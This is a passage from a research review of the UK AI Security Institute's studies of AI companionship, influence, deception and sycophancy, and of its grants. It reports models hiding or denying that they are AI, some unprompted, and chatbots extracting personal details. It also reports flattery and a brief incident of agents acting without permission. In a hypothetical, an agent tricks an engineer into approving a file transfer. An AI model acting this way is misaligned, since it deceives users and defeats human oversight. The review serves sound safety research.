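Averages for the general population can also hide harm to a minority. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from AI companions. Unhappiness may also lead such people to seek support, so the association does not show which came first.

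Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Reddit users who mentioned Replika, a companion app. The researchers compared these users' posts from the year before they first mentioned it with their posts from the year after, and with the posts of similar users. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their past posts can't rule out that a bereavement or a break-up led both to the app and to the distress. However, the study covers far longer than a month, and its subjects chose to use a companion themselves.

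### The Character.AI outage

AISI also studied how people react when an AI companion suddenly becomes unavailable. It looked at the Reddit community for Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The community has about 2.5 million members and normally averages about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, AISI recorded more than 30 times that average, and negative posts jumped. In many posts written during outages, users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which AISI calls symptoms of withdrawal. Some described losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities.

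Outages have an advantage over questionnaires because users don't choose when an outage happens, so a burst of distress straight afterwards is very likely to be a response to losing the service. Individual accounts support this. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user describes having a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. An outage did not necessarily distress every user, according to the same study.

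The surge in posts doesn't show how common dependence is, because a count of posts doesn't give the number of people affected or the number who could have been. The surge was about 1,000 posts an hour (30 times 33), which would represent 0.04% of the community's members if each post came from a different person. But one person may post several times, many members may no longer use Character.AI, and many Character.AI users have never joined the community. People who weren't bothered had no reason to post, and some of those who did post were probably asking whether the site was down.

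AISI would also need a comparison with other services. Users of an online game or a banking app complain in large numbers when it fails, and few people would call that emotional dependence. The descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence of dependence than the number of posts, but AISI did not publish the share of posts that contained them.

Other research on Reddit posts has the same difficulty, and how researchers choose the posts can determine what they find. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of 334 posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. This sample can show what people mean by addiction but not how common it is, because everyone in it had already reported or feared the problem. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that, of 1,506 posts in a community for people with AI partners, 71% mentioned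 no harm and 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction. People who are happy with an AI partner may be more likely to join such a community, and those who have given one up in distress may have left.

These accounts are more useful for showing what dependence looks like. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers describe skipping meals to stay in a story, neglecting a friend, and feeling that they had abandoned their characters when they tried to quit. Researchers could ask a random sample of users about such experiences to estimate how common they are.

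### Does training on first impressions select for the wrong behaviour?

In post-training, developers commonly use people's judgements of a model's replies. Kirk and colleagues point out that people usually make these judgements in single, brief interactions, when warmth is most appealing. If raters favour the warmer reply, training will make the model warmer. Users then talk to that model for months, and they remain attached to it even as its appeal fades. The argument resembles a familiar complaint that social media recommendation systems learned from what people clicked on rather than what they were later glad to have seen.

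The trial supports the first step well, because the warm models' large lead at the first meeting overstated how engaging people would find them a month later.

After four weeks, people still rated the warm models as more engaging than the cold ones, though by a smaller margin, so a company choosing a model on those ratings would still have picked a warm one. If ratings had kept changing at the same speed, the cold models would have caught up after another 11 or 12 conversations. But the ratings might not have kept changing, since people may get used to a model quickly and then stop changing their minds.

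The researchers made their model warmer with a vector, not by training it on raters' choices, so the trial did not test whether preference training caused the rise in relationship-seeking among commercial models. Companies may also have made their products friendlier on purpose. Kirk and colleagues say only that short-term preferences "may explain" the trend.

The claim that the selected behaviour harms users has the least support. Over the month, warmth neither improved nor worsened users' health on average. It made them more attached to a model that was no more helpful, which is a poor result for users but a milder one than harm.

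Waiting longer before measuring success would not necessarily help. A company might judge its chatbot by how many users were still active after six months. But attachment could keep people coming back even as they enjoyed the conversations less, so a model chosen this way might be worse for them than one chosen on first impressions. The company would need to ask users whether they were glad they had spent the time, or check whether their lives had improved.

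Commercial pressure might lead companies to make their chatbots moderately warm, because people enjoy that level most and don't like the warmest possible chatbot. In this trial, people also became most attached at the moderate level.

One remedy is to let users choose between a friendly and a businesslike manner, and Kirk and colleagues note that major providers have begun to offer this choice. However, Enock and Margetts report that 75% of regular users in the Oxford survey said they did not usually change a chatbot's tone, so for most people the company's default determines it. The 2024 survey suggests that many would have asked for a more formal default than the one they now have, though some might have found it dull.

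### What a month can show about agency

The warm models influenced people in AISI's sense because they produced feelings that people would not otherwise have had. Changing one layer of a model altered how attached people became and how much AI companionship they wanted in future. A single session with the same models had no detectable effect on people's desire for AI companionship a month later, so repeated sessions seem to matter.

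A person can be attached to an AI system without losing agency. A widower who enjoys a nightly chat with one, knows what it is and would choose it again is running his own life. He would have lost some agency if he wanted to stop and couldn't, or if the habit had gradually replaced friendships he valued more. He might also lose some if the company that runs the system could use his affection to sell him things or change his views.

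The trial provides little evidence on the first of these possibilities, because nobody tried to quit. Kirk and colleagues took the last measurements in the final session, so their results can't show how long the sadness lasted. On the second, they suggest that companionship with AI may crowd out healthier activities. They didn't observe this in the trial, where participants' social health did not decline, but ten minutes a day is too little time to crowd out much. The teenagers who wrote about giving up sleep and schoolwork used chatbots far more heavily, and the trial admitted only adults.

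The third possibility may matter most for gradual disempowerment, and Kirk and colleagues have collected evidence on it. Each week, participants talked with the model about a moral dilemma, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to continue with the study. They left the results for a separate paper. If people gave way more often to a model they had grown attached to, the short conversations in AISI's persuasion experiments would understate how much a long-term companion could influence them.

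Reliance is the trial's closest measure of people handing over judgement to the model. It combined wanting to take problems to the model between sessions with acting on what it had said. People who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than the policy group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Someone talking about her own job or marriage has more advice to act on than someone debating transport policy, which could explain the initial gap but less easily explains why it grew. Four weekly readings are too few to tell whether the gap would have kept growing over a year or levelled off once people had learned what the model was good for.

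A month of conversations also changed some opinions about AI in general. People who had talked to warm models were 11 points more inclined to say that AI systems seem conscious and 5 points more inclined to believe that they are, though most still did not believe it. Such views could eventually affect public policy, for example if voters had to decide whether AI systems should have legal rights. Many of those voters would have formed their impressions in private conversations with a model whose manner a company had chosen.

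## Tests of deception, disclosure and flattery

In the relationship trial, AISI's researchers set how the model behaved towards people and measured how those people changed. Other AISI studies test the model's behaviour itself, such as whether it discloses that it is an AI or tells users what they want to hear. Some involve no live users, so they are quick to run but don't show how the behaviour affects people.

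### A game of secrets

In its May 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) described a game in which a detective chats with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The researchers tell some targets to be honest and others to lie, so the detective has to ask questions that might expose a liar. AISI designed a chatbot to seem as human as possible and play either role. It has to draw information out of a person when it plays the detective, and may have to keep up a false story under questioning when it plays the target.

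*Who are you?* (2026) recounts Alan Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. AISI's more practical aims were to measure how well AI can extract personal information, learn which deceptive strategies it uses and find out whether some groups of people are easier to deceive, without exposing anyone to harm.

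In her December 2025 talk, Gausen said that 16,000 people had played games of this kind and that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secret information. The researchers gave players an incentive not to share information with an AI partner.

She gave no success rates and did not name the models or describe the human players they beat. With 16,000 participants, even a small lead over humans could be statistically significant, so "superhuman" might mean a huge advantage or a slight one. As of November 2026, searches had found no paper with the full results and AISI's blog had no post about the game, so the talk appears to be the only source for the claim.

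Gausen defined deception as deliberately misinforming someone, which is also different from extracting a secret. The two probably overlapped in the game, since an AI that players recognised would have had more trouble getting them to talk.

Outside studies make the claim more plausible but don't confirm it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers built chatbots to coax personal details out of people. 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 participants disclosed something to the two most successful versions, compared with 12 of 50 who filled in a form instead. The difference is large, but a form is a much weaker comparison than a skilled human questioner.

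*RogueAI* (2026) describes a public game in which Italian-speaking players questioned AI agents to find the deceptive one. The players succeeded in 56.6% of 415 sessions. A simple statistical model that used only surface features of the agents' replies was right 75.6% of the time, so the replies contained clues that most players missed.

If a model wins the game because researchers told it to, the result shows ability but doesn't show that the model would deceive anyone unprompted. AISI researchers Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) urge caution on this point in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too ready to see human traits in other creatures. The same caution applies to the agenda's description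 of the game, in which AI might "read human intentions".

### Whether AI systems admit to being AI

People are not very good at recognising AI without help. *Who are you?* reports that in an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people who chatted to a bot for two minutes identified it correctly only 60% of the time. Someone who mistakes an AI for a person may trust its advice too much or fall for a scam. The simplest protection is to ask whether it is an AI, but this works only if it answers honestly.

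*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers first surveyed 503 UK adults, of whom 63% had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. They found rarer cases in Reddit discussions, including fake dating profiles and financial scams. They also included AI companions, whose users know at first that they are talking to a machine but may lose sight of it.

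They then asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out the truth in such situations. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Some asked directly, while others asked whether the other party was married, suggested a video call or tried to trip up the software by asking for a recipe.

AISI's *RealityTest* summary gives the main result as "only 31% of people ask directly", but 31% is the share of replies. Each participant responded to four situations, so the share of people who asked directly at least once is probably higher. The researchers also put some answers, such as "I would ask if it was an AI", in a separate category for people who made no explicit attempt, so the figure may understate how direct people are. People were least direct in the deceptive situations, including dating, where the question could offend a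 real match.

The researchers used only the direct questions in the main test. They gave 17 text models and six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without telling them whether to disclose that they were AI. Another AI model graded the answers, counting only a clear admission as disclosure. Its grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample of 305 answers.

Text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and speech models between 10% and 57%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so a company's training choices may matter a great deal. The researchers also counted evasive answers as failures, so a model with a low rate did not necessarily lie often.

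The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, more than the choice of model (18% and 10%), while language made little difference. A developer who tested a model only on "Are you a robot?" could therefore get a misleadingly good result. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, used a small set of artificial English questions, and the new collection was partly meant to address that weakness.

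The most worrying result is that a dishonest business, with no technical skill, could usually stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. The researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the three best models in text and the three best in speech, and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%.

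An independent test of eight leading models, Wynne's *Is This a Bot?*, supports the finding. All eight hid their identity when told to, and seven also claimed to be human without instruction when doing so helped them complete a task.

Gausen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a California law already require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Their benchmark gives regulators a way to check this, but its situations came from UK participants and English-language discussions. People also wrote their questions for imaginary conversations, and someone who really suspects a fraudster might press harder or end the conversation.

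### How phrasing invites flattery

Sycophancy is harder to test than disclosure because agreement is often justified. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) changed only how a user expressed the same idea, so the test did not require deciding when agreement was correct.

The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine on which reasonable people might disagree. One was whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, which affirmed or denied the idea as a plain claim, a belief or a firm conviction. The beliefs and convictions were attributed to either "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded ten times to each of the 440 prompts, made up of the 40 questions and 400 statements.

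Two AI graders scored every answer from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum of 15. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher than answers to questions, which scored close to zero. The gap is about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale. The median score in the study was 1, so a minority of very sycophantic answers probably produced much of the gap.

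The models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, and when prompts used "I believe" rather than "the user believes". GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the two newer models. The graders disagreed considerably about how sycophantic the answers were overall, so the comparisons between phrasings are more reliable than the scores.

Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from how the researchers measured it. Someone who only asks a question has not expressed a view, so the model has little to agree with and will almost certainly score low for "excessive agreement". The effect of certainty is better evidence that models respond to the user's confidence, because every user in those comparisons had taken a position.

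The researchers also tried to reduce the problem. They compared several instructions on the statements and estimated the level of sycophancy on a statistical scale where lower is better:

| What the model did with a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Repeated it and answered | 1.13 |
| Repeated it and answered "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 |
| Turned it into a question and answered | 0.16 |
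| Answered a question that a second model had made from it | −0.55 |

Rewording users' statements as questions worked better than telling the model not to flatter. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* article recommends rewording to developers and advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. This advice is easy to follow and gives users more control over the answer they get. But Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewording could subtly change a user's meaning, and that some people who write about a painful experience want sympathy more than a balanced assessment.

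AISI's study used only artificial prompts, and each conversation lasted one turn. Anthropic has published figures from real use, quoted in Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* (2026). An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. AISI's study also found more flattery on relationships than on medical subjects, so the pattern does not seem to come only from artificial prompts.

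### From automated tests to human trials

Gausen listed five ways to measure influence, roughly in order of complexity and cost. The table's last column adds a question each method leaves open.

| Method | What researchers do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmarks | Check whether a model agrees to influence someone improperly | Whether it would succeed |
| Automated conversations | Let the model talk to a simulated user over several turns | Whether a real person would react in the same way |
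| Red teaming | Have experts try to provoke bad behaviour | How often ordinary users would meet it |
| Usage monitoring | Study records of real conversations | What users would have done without the AI |
| Randomised trials with people | Compare people who had different conversations | Whether the result holds for later models |

RealityTest illustrates Gausen's point that testing a model alone can miss its effect on the user. Its researchers graded more than 1.7 million answers, but the grades don't show whether people who got evasive replies went on to hand over their bank details.

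A trial can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Some saw a label identifying it as AI, some saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. In the control group, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label could add very little. The notice did reduce persuasion. A model could therefore pass RealityTest perfectly and still leave people unaware that it intended to persuade them, even though knowing this would have made them more careful. An honest answer about identity would matter much more in a scam, where victims believe they are talking to a human.

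Trials are slow, however. AISI's relationship trial ended in June 2025, and the paper came out in December. For RealityTest, the researchers collected people's questions in mid-April 2026 and published the results on 8 June. Developers can now run the same questions on every new model, while a month-long trial needs new volunteers each time. Researchers also cannot ethically expose people to serious manipulation.

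Trials are most worthwhile when researchers use them to decide which automated scores deserve attention. Kirk and colleagues did this when they compared existing models with the level of warmth that made people most attached. AISI could do the same for flattery by testing whether people who get more sycophantic advice make worse decisions. Without such a trial, a fall in a sycophancy score shows only that the model writes differently. Even if scores matched effects well, researchers would need to recheck the match from time to time, because a new model might influence people in ways the score does not capture.

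### A link in the chain to loss of control

In its agenda, the AI Security Institute calls the behaviours in the deduction game "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". This is Gausen's "weak link" argument that many AI safeguards depend on a person who approves requests, reads warnings or holds a password, and that an AI system may be able to manipulate that person.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software and needs an engineer's approval to copy files to an outside server. It learns from casual questions which engineer approves requests without reading them. It then writes to her under a colleague's name and describes the transfer as routine. The agent must be able to extract information, hide its identity and tell a plausible story, but it needs no unusual hacking skill. AISI planned further work on this problem, including tests of whether models can infer what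 people think and research on how AI could be used to trick staff during cyberattacks.

AI agents have already acted against real people and organisations without permission, in the incident that AISI identified during a routine cyber evaluation.

The published studies support parts of this chain better than they support the whole. An engineer trained to expect manipulation may be harder to fool than a volunteer in an online game, and AISI has not published a trial with people who oversee AI systems. The sycophancy study covered hobbies and health, so it does not show whether a model would also defer to an overseer who stated that the model's work was safe.

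The disclosure results also point to a problem that can arise even when AI is under human control. When a model hides its identity because a business told it to, the business is fully in control but the customer loses out. She may share information or accept a decision that she would have questioned had she known no human was involved. Wynne's finding is closer to AISI's concern about control, because the seven models that claimed to be human had not been told to lie.

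## The Societal Resilience team's priorities and the research it funded

The Societal Resilience team studies what happens when banks, schools, hospitals and households adopt AI in large numbers, which AISI's experiments with individual users cannot show. The team set out its approach in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* in the summer of 2025.

AISI argued there that the greatest risks of a new technology usually come from how people deploy and adopt it. The team was to monitor how different sectors were using advanced AI and give the government evidence-based risk assessments. It also meant to propose remedies that regulators, researchers and groups of users could apply, not just AI companies. This fits Chin's point that developers can do little at the source about a gradual loss of control.

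### Four priorities

The team started with four subjects. One was critical overreliance, by which AISI meant depending too much on AI for decisions that keep energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks running, which could lead to accidents or widespread failures. Another was emotional dependence on companions and other human-like systems, which might leave users, especially young people, unhealthily attached and open to manipulation. AISI already had data on emotional dependence from the month-long trial of warm and cold models it had just finished, but only for adults.

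The Societal Resilience team's focus on fraud and crime overlapped with the work of AISI's criminal misuse team. Criminals were already using AI to write more convincing scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent. In early 2026 AISI published a method for measuring how much text-based models can help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

Financial instability was the fourth subject. If many AI agents interpret news the same way, they may all sell at once, and the fall in price may make them sell more. A liquidity crisis follows when sellers can no longer find buyers at a reasonable price. The US stock market crash of May 2010 showed how quickly simpler trading programs could produce such a spiral.

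Below these priorities, AISI named subjects it was "interested in monitoring", including the labour market, the information people receive, and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice. Several of these, including justice and the labour market, are more closely related to gradual disempowerment than the priorities are. In its May agenda, AISI had still listed labour market changes among the large-scale risks it planned to model.

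### Why slow changes fit the criteria badly

To qualify as a priority, a risk had to come from current or near-term AI systems and be able to cause serious harm. AISI also had to believe it could "feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate" the harm.

Fraud meets all these conditions. Victims notice that their money has gone, banks record the payments and the police count the reports. If scams rise from 200 to 300 a year for every 100,000 customers, the team can see the increase and check whether a new warning on bank transfers brings the number down.

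Suppose officers in a council planning department use AI to draft decisions on building applications. In the first year they change 12% of the drafts, and six years later they change 2%. Nobody has lost money, and applicants get answers sooner. The figures could mean that the AI has learned the council's policies or that the officers have stopped reading the drafts. Even if the officers have stopped reading, the team has no incident to record. The obvious remedy is to pay for more careful checking, but that is hard to justify when nobody has complained.

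Gradual disempowerment also fits the other conditions poorly. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every role, which goes beyond most readings of "near-term". A research team can only advise on some of their remedies, such as taxing AI revenue and reforming democratic procedures, which are up to ministers and parliaments.

AISI's wording on overreliance has the same bias towards visible failure. If the AI that runs a power grid never breaks down, its operators may slowly forget how to manage without it, until the government can no longer take the work back. AISI could call this a vulnerability, but there would be no accident to record. Kulveit and colleagues see the loss of that ability as the harm itself. Some precautions would address both concerns, such as making operators run the grid without AI several times a year.

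The criteria are reasonable for a new team. Ministers want to know about harms that people suffer now, and researchers can't tell whether their advice has reduced a problem they can't observe. But AISI also justified the team by arguing that government should study questions that might otherwise go unstudied. Banks and police forces have strong reasons to study fraud, but hardly anyone profits from finding out whether planning officers still read the drafts. By that argument, the criteria should give slow changes higher priority.

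The team's planned methods were broader than its priorities. It wanted to map which sectors and groups use frontier AI, and for which tasks, including unapproved uses such as a caseworker pasting files into a chatbot without telling her manager. Repeating the map every year could show how many decisions were moving to AI, even if the team collected the data for another purpose.

### The Systemic Safety Grants

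AISI began funding outside research on society before the Societal Resilience team existed. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million in grants at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, the grants were meant to help explain how society could adapt to the changes AI brings. Applications opened that October for a first phase worth £4 million. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, Ian Hogarth gave deepfakes and unexpected failures of AI systems as examples of what researchers might study. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), the programme would extend the institute's work by drawing on universities, industry laboratories and civil society.

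More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers reduced the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. It announced them on 3 April 2025 in *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each project could receive up to £200,000 for about a year's work, for a total of at most £4 million. The government had promised more money in later phases, but by the middle of 2025 AISI's *Grants* page described only this round, which had already closed to applications.

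Judging by their titles, about six of the 20 projects concern people who use AI to make decisions or do their jobs. The rest range from wearable devices that record their surroundings to AI agents that might learn to collude.

Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher in Oxford's law faculty, lead *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, the project closest to personal agency. Philosophers call two options "on a par" when neither is better but they are not equal either. For example, a patient may be torn between an operation with a quick recovery and one with a longer-lasting result. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a day less in hospital, would make it the better choice. Often it doesn't, and the patient still has to decide what she cares about more. When a system scores one operation 71 and the other 70, whoever set the weights behind the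 scores has already made that decision for her, and the scores don't show it.

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, Hawes said that more and more people use AI for life-changing decisions, with no guarantee that it helps them choose in line with their own values. He and Chang planned to build a system that can recognise hard choices and help people structure them. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job faces such a choice. A system that left the decision to her would protect her agency, unless she then asked another chatbot for a straight answer.

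AISI seems to have meant the same project when it described research on helping "AI systems make safer and more aligned choices", although Hawes was talking about people's choices rather than the AI's.

Three researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities received a grant for *Guiding the boots on the ground*, a project on the ethical and safe use of AI in the public sector. It is probably the one AISI summarised as assessing the risks of AI adoption in local government decisions. If so, it would cover cases like the planning department, where the question is whether officials still exercise judgement.

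A team at Ulster University proposed to study AI agents in judicial decision-making. A judge who signs a judgment drafted by an AI agent remains legally responsible for it, even if the agent chose which precedents mattered. The project's title does not make clear whether the team wanted to examine the dangers of such tools, develop one, or both.

Two more projects concern work. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads *Work for AI Safety*, on what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks. AISI's summary of the awards mentions training union workers about AI risks, which probably refers to this project. The training could help workers influence how their employer uses AI, so the project might strengthen their agency as well as measure it. King's College London and two robotics companies are studying the skills people need to work safely with automated machines. The summary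 also mentions the effect of automation on operators' skills, and loss of skill is something AISI's study of personal advice could not measure.

The projects should have finished around spring 2026. As of 26 October, AISI had not announced their findings in the title of any blog post. Academics usually publish in journals and on their universities' websites, so the blog is a poor guide to what the grants produced.

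### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened a second programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. Its four areas were safeguards (measures against misuse), control (restrictions that hold even if an AI system tries to cause harm), alignment and societal resilience, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000, and AISI promised a decision within 12 weeks, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*.

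The UK government presented the fund as a way to protect national security and raise public confidence, so that more of the economy would adopt AI. Research into whether adopting AI reduces people's influence does not fit easily with that purpose. A proposal on the subject would still have been eligible, since AISI welcomed other ideas relevant to safe and secure AI.

The Societal Resilience team said late in the application period that it was funding work on its four priorities through the Challenge Fund. It published the statement no earlier than 17 July 2025, and applications closed on 1 August, according to the government's register of contracts and grants (Contracts Finder, 2025). Applicants who learned of the priorities from the statement therefore had about two weeks at most to apply. Others may have heard of them sooner, because AISI held an online session in June about the research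 its teams wanted.

The fund's terms favoured short projects with clear stages, such as experiments with a known end date. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported progress against agreed milestones. A researcher who wanted to follow 50 councils for ten years could spend at most £20,000 a year, or £400 per council, and might have little to report for the first few years.

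A web search found no published list of the fund's recipients, so whether it paid for any work on gradual disempowerment remains unknown.

### The Alignment Project

More is public about the Alignment Project, the largest of the three programmes.

| Programme | Opened | Money announced | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | £8.5 million, with £4 million in the first phase | Up to £200,000 |
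| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million, with partners | £50,000 to £1 million |

The project's scope makes it unlikely to fund research on gradual disempowerment. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions are about harmful acts by AI systems, but gradual disempowerment can happen without such acts.

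AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first 60 projects, which were chosen from more than 800 applications. In one, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. In another, physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* describes a further grant, which pays five researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

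The third project in AISI's announcement is the closest to the subject. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a desired result. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems in use. The same tools might help someone study which rules would keep a government responsive to citizens whose work it no longer needs, but AISI described the project's aim as balancing capability with safety.

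OpenAI, one of the project's funders, lists economic theory and cognitive science among the project's subjects, so one of the other grants may be closer to the team's priorities.

The funding also reflects priorities, though not only AISI's. The Alignment Project has nearly seven times the funding of the first round of systemic grants, and OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million alone exceeds that whole round. AI companies have more commercial reason to fund work on making models follow instructions than research on whether their customers' employees still have bargaining power.

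In February 2026 AISI expected to open a second round that summer. It later wrote on its website (*The Alignment Project*) that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to offer other academic grants.

### The agreements with ElevenLabs and Microsoft

Unlike grants, company partnerships could give AISI access to products and perhaps to records of how people use them. In *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, published in February 2026, AISI named two questions for joint research: how well people can tell an AI from a human in a live voice conversation, and how their belief about who is speaking affects their trust and behaviour.

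ElevenLabs agreed to give AISI access to its most advanced voice models for large controlled studies over three years. One of these would examine whether people reveal more when they think they are talking to a human. Researchers have to separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of who the listener thinks is speaking. They could connect half the participants to a person and half to an AI agent, then tell half of each group that the caller is human and the other half that it is an AI. A law requiring AI callers to identify themselves would protect people if they revealed more whenever they believed the caller was human, but it would help much less if they revealed more to the AI even when they knew what it was.

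These were still plans when the two sides extended their agreement in June. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), they said they would continue the voice studies and look at how an AI agent's characteristics affect what users think of the conversation. AISI published RealityTest on the same day, but it did not test whether listeners can hear the difference between a human and an AI.

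The June memorandum is voluntary and has no legal force. It also covers the use of AI in public services, and ElevenLabs had launched a product for governments shortly before the February agreement. The government may therefore want to use the voice systems whose effects on people its own institute is studying, as with the Anthropic agreement of 2025. The memorandum states that it does not affect later purchasing decisions.

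Agreements of this kind sometimes produce little. The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* cites an investigation by the trade publication Computing, which found that a similar memorandum with OpenAI had produced no formal trials across government eight months after it was signed. That memorandum is weak evidence about AISI's research, because it mainly tested the government's interest in using AI, and AISI has a better record of finishing large experiments.

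Microsoft's May 2026 agreement with AISI is mostly about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its one line on society is a plan to study how conversational AI "systems interact with users in sensitive contexts", according to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The institute did not say which contexts. They could include health, grief or debt, all of which would bear on emotional dependence. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* repeats the line almost word for word. Microsoft signed an agreement with the American testing centre at the same time, but does not mention society in its description of that agreement.

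Neither side said whether Microsoft would share records of real conversations. Those records would be more useful for studying agency than another model to test. By late October, no post on AISI's blog had a title that mentioned results from either partnership.

### The "Societal Impacts" team

The voice studies could belong to either stream because they concern both fraud and influence on listeners. Some of AISI's job adverts make the division harder to follow by referring to a "Societal Impacts team", a name that does not appear in its agenda's list of research areas.

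AISI was already using the name "Societal Impacts" soon after the renaming in early 2025, when it advertised for researchers to join a team of that name under Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor. The researchers would study crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The advert's sample question was whether AI can change people's political views, which falls under Human Influence.

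Another 2025 advert, AISI's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, placed the Societal Resilience team under the same man and gave his title as Societal Impacts Research Director. This suggests that Societal Impacts was then the wider unit and included both streams.

AISI's *Research Engineer* advert, which had a deadline of 21 June 2026, still used the name Societal Impacts for the team that was hiring. One of its sample projects is a game in which people and AI systems talk to one another, much like the detective game from Human Influence. Another is a tool for collecting public information about AI agents, which resembles work by Societal Resilience. These projects again suggest that Societal Impacts covers both.

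Some evidence suggests a narrower meaning for "Societal Impacts". An undated advert for the Societal Resilience team, also titled *Research Engineer*, lists almost the same risks and adds critical overreliance. In June 2026 AISI was also recruiting for Human Influence as a team with its own mandate, so "Societal Impacts" could have become another name for Societal Resilience by then. It is more likely an umbrella term for both streams, but AISI has not publicly explained how the names relate.

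## Measuring what people hand over to AI agents

The Societal Resilience team wanted to know who was using advanced AI and for what, but companies keep most usage records private. As a partial substitute, AISI used public lists of software for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. An AI model by itself only produces text. To check a bank balance or send an email, it needs a tool, a function in another program that it can call. An agent's tools therefore limit what it can do, and a record of new tools gives some idea of which jobs people may soon hand over.

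Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. A calendar server, for example, might have one tool for viewing appointments and others for adding, moving and deleting them. Developers publish thousands of these servers on websites such as GitHub, where researchers can count them without a company's permission.

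### Five levels of autonomy in finance

In its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute applied this method to finance. It gathered 27,899 listings from three public sources and found more than 1,000 finance-related servers. An AI model sorted these servers into five levels of autonomy based on what their tools let an agent do, and people reviewed the results.

AISI calls the top two levels "execution-capable". The example below shows how such a scale might apply to a woman who uses an agent to manage her savings. The wording of the levels is not AISI's.

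1. The agent reads share prices and reports them to her.
2. It also looks at her account and suggests what to buy.
3. It fills in an order, which has no effect until she confirms it.
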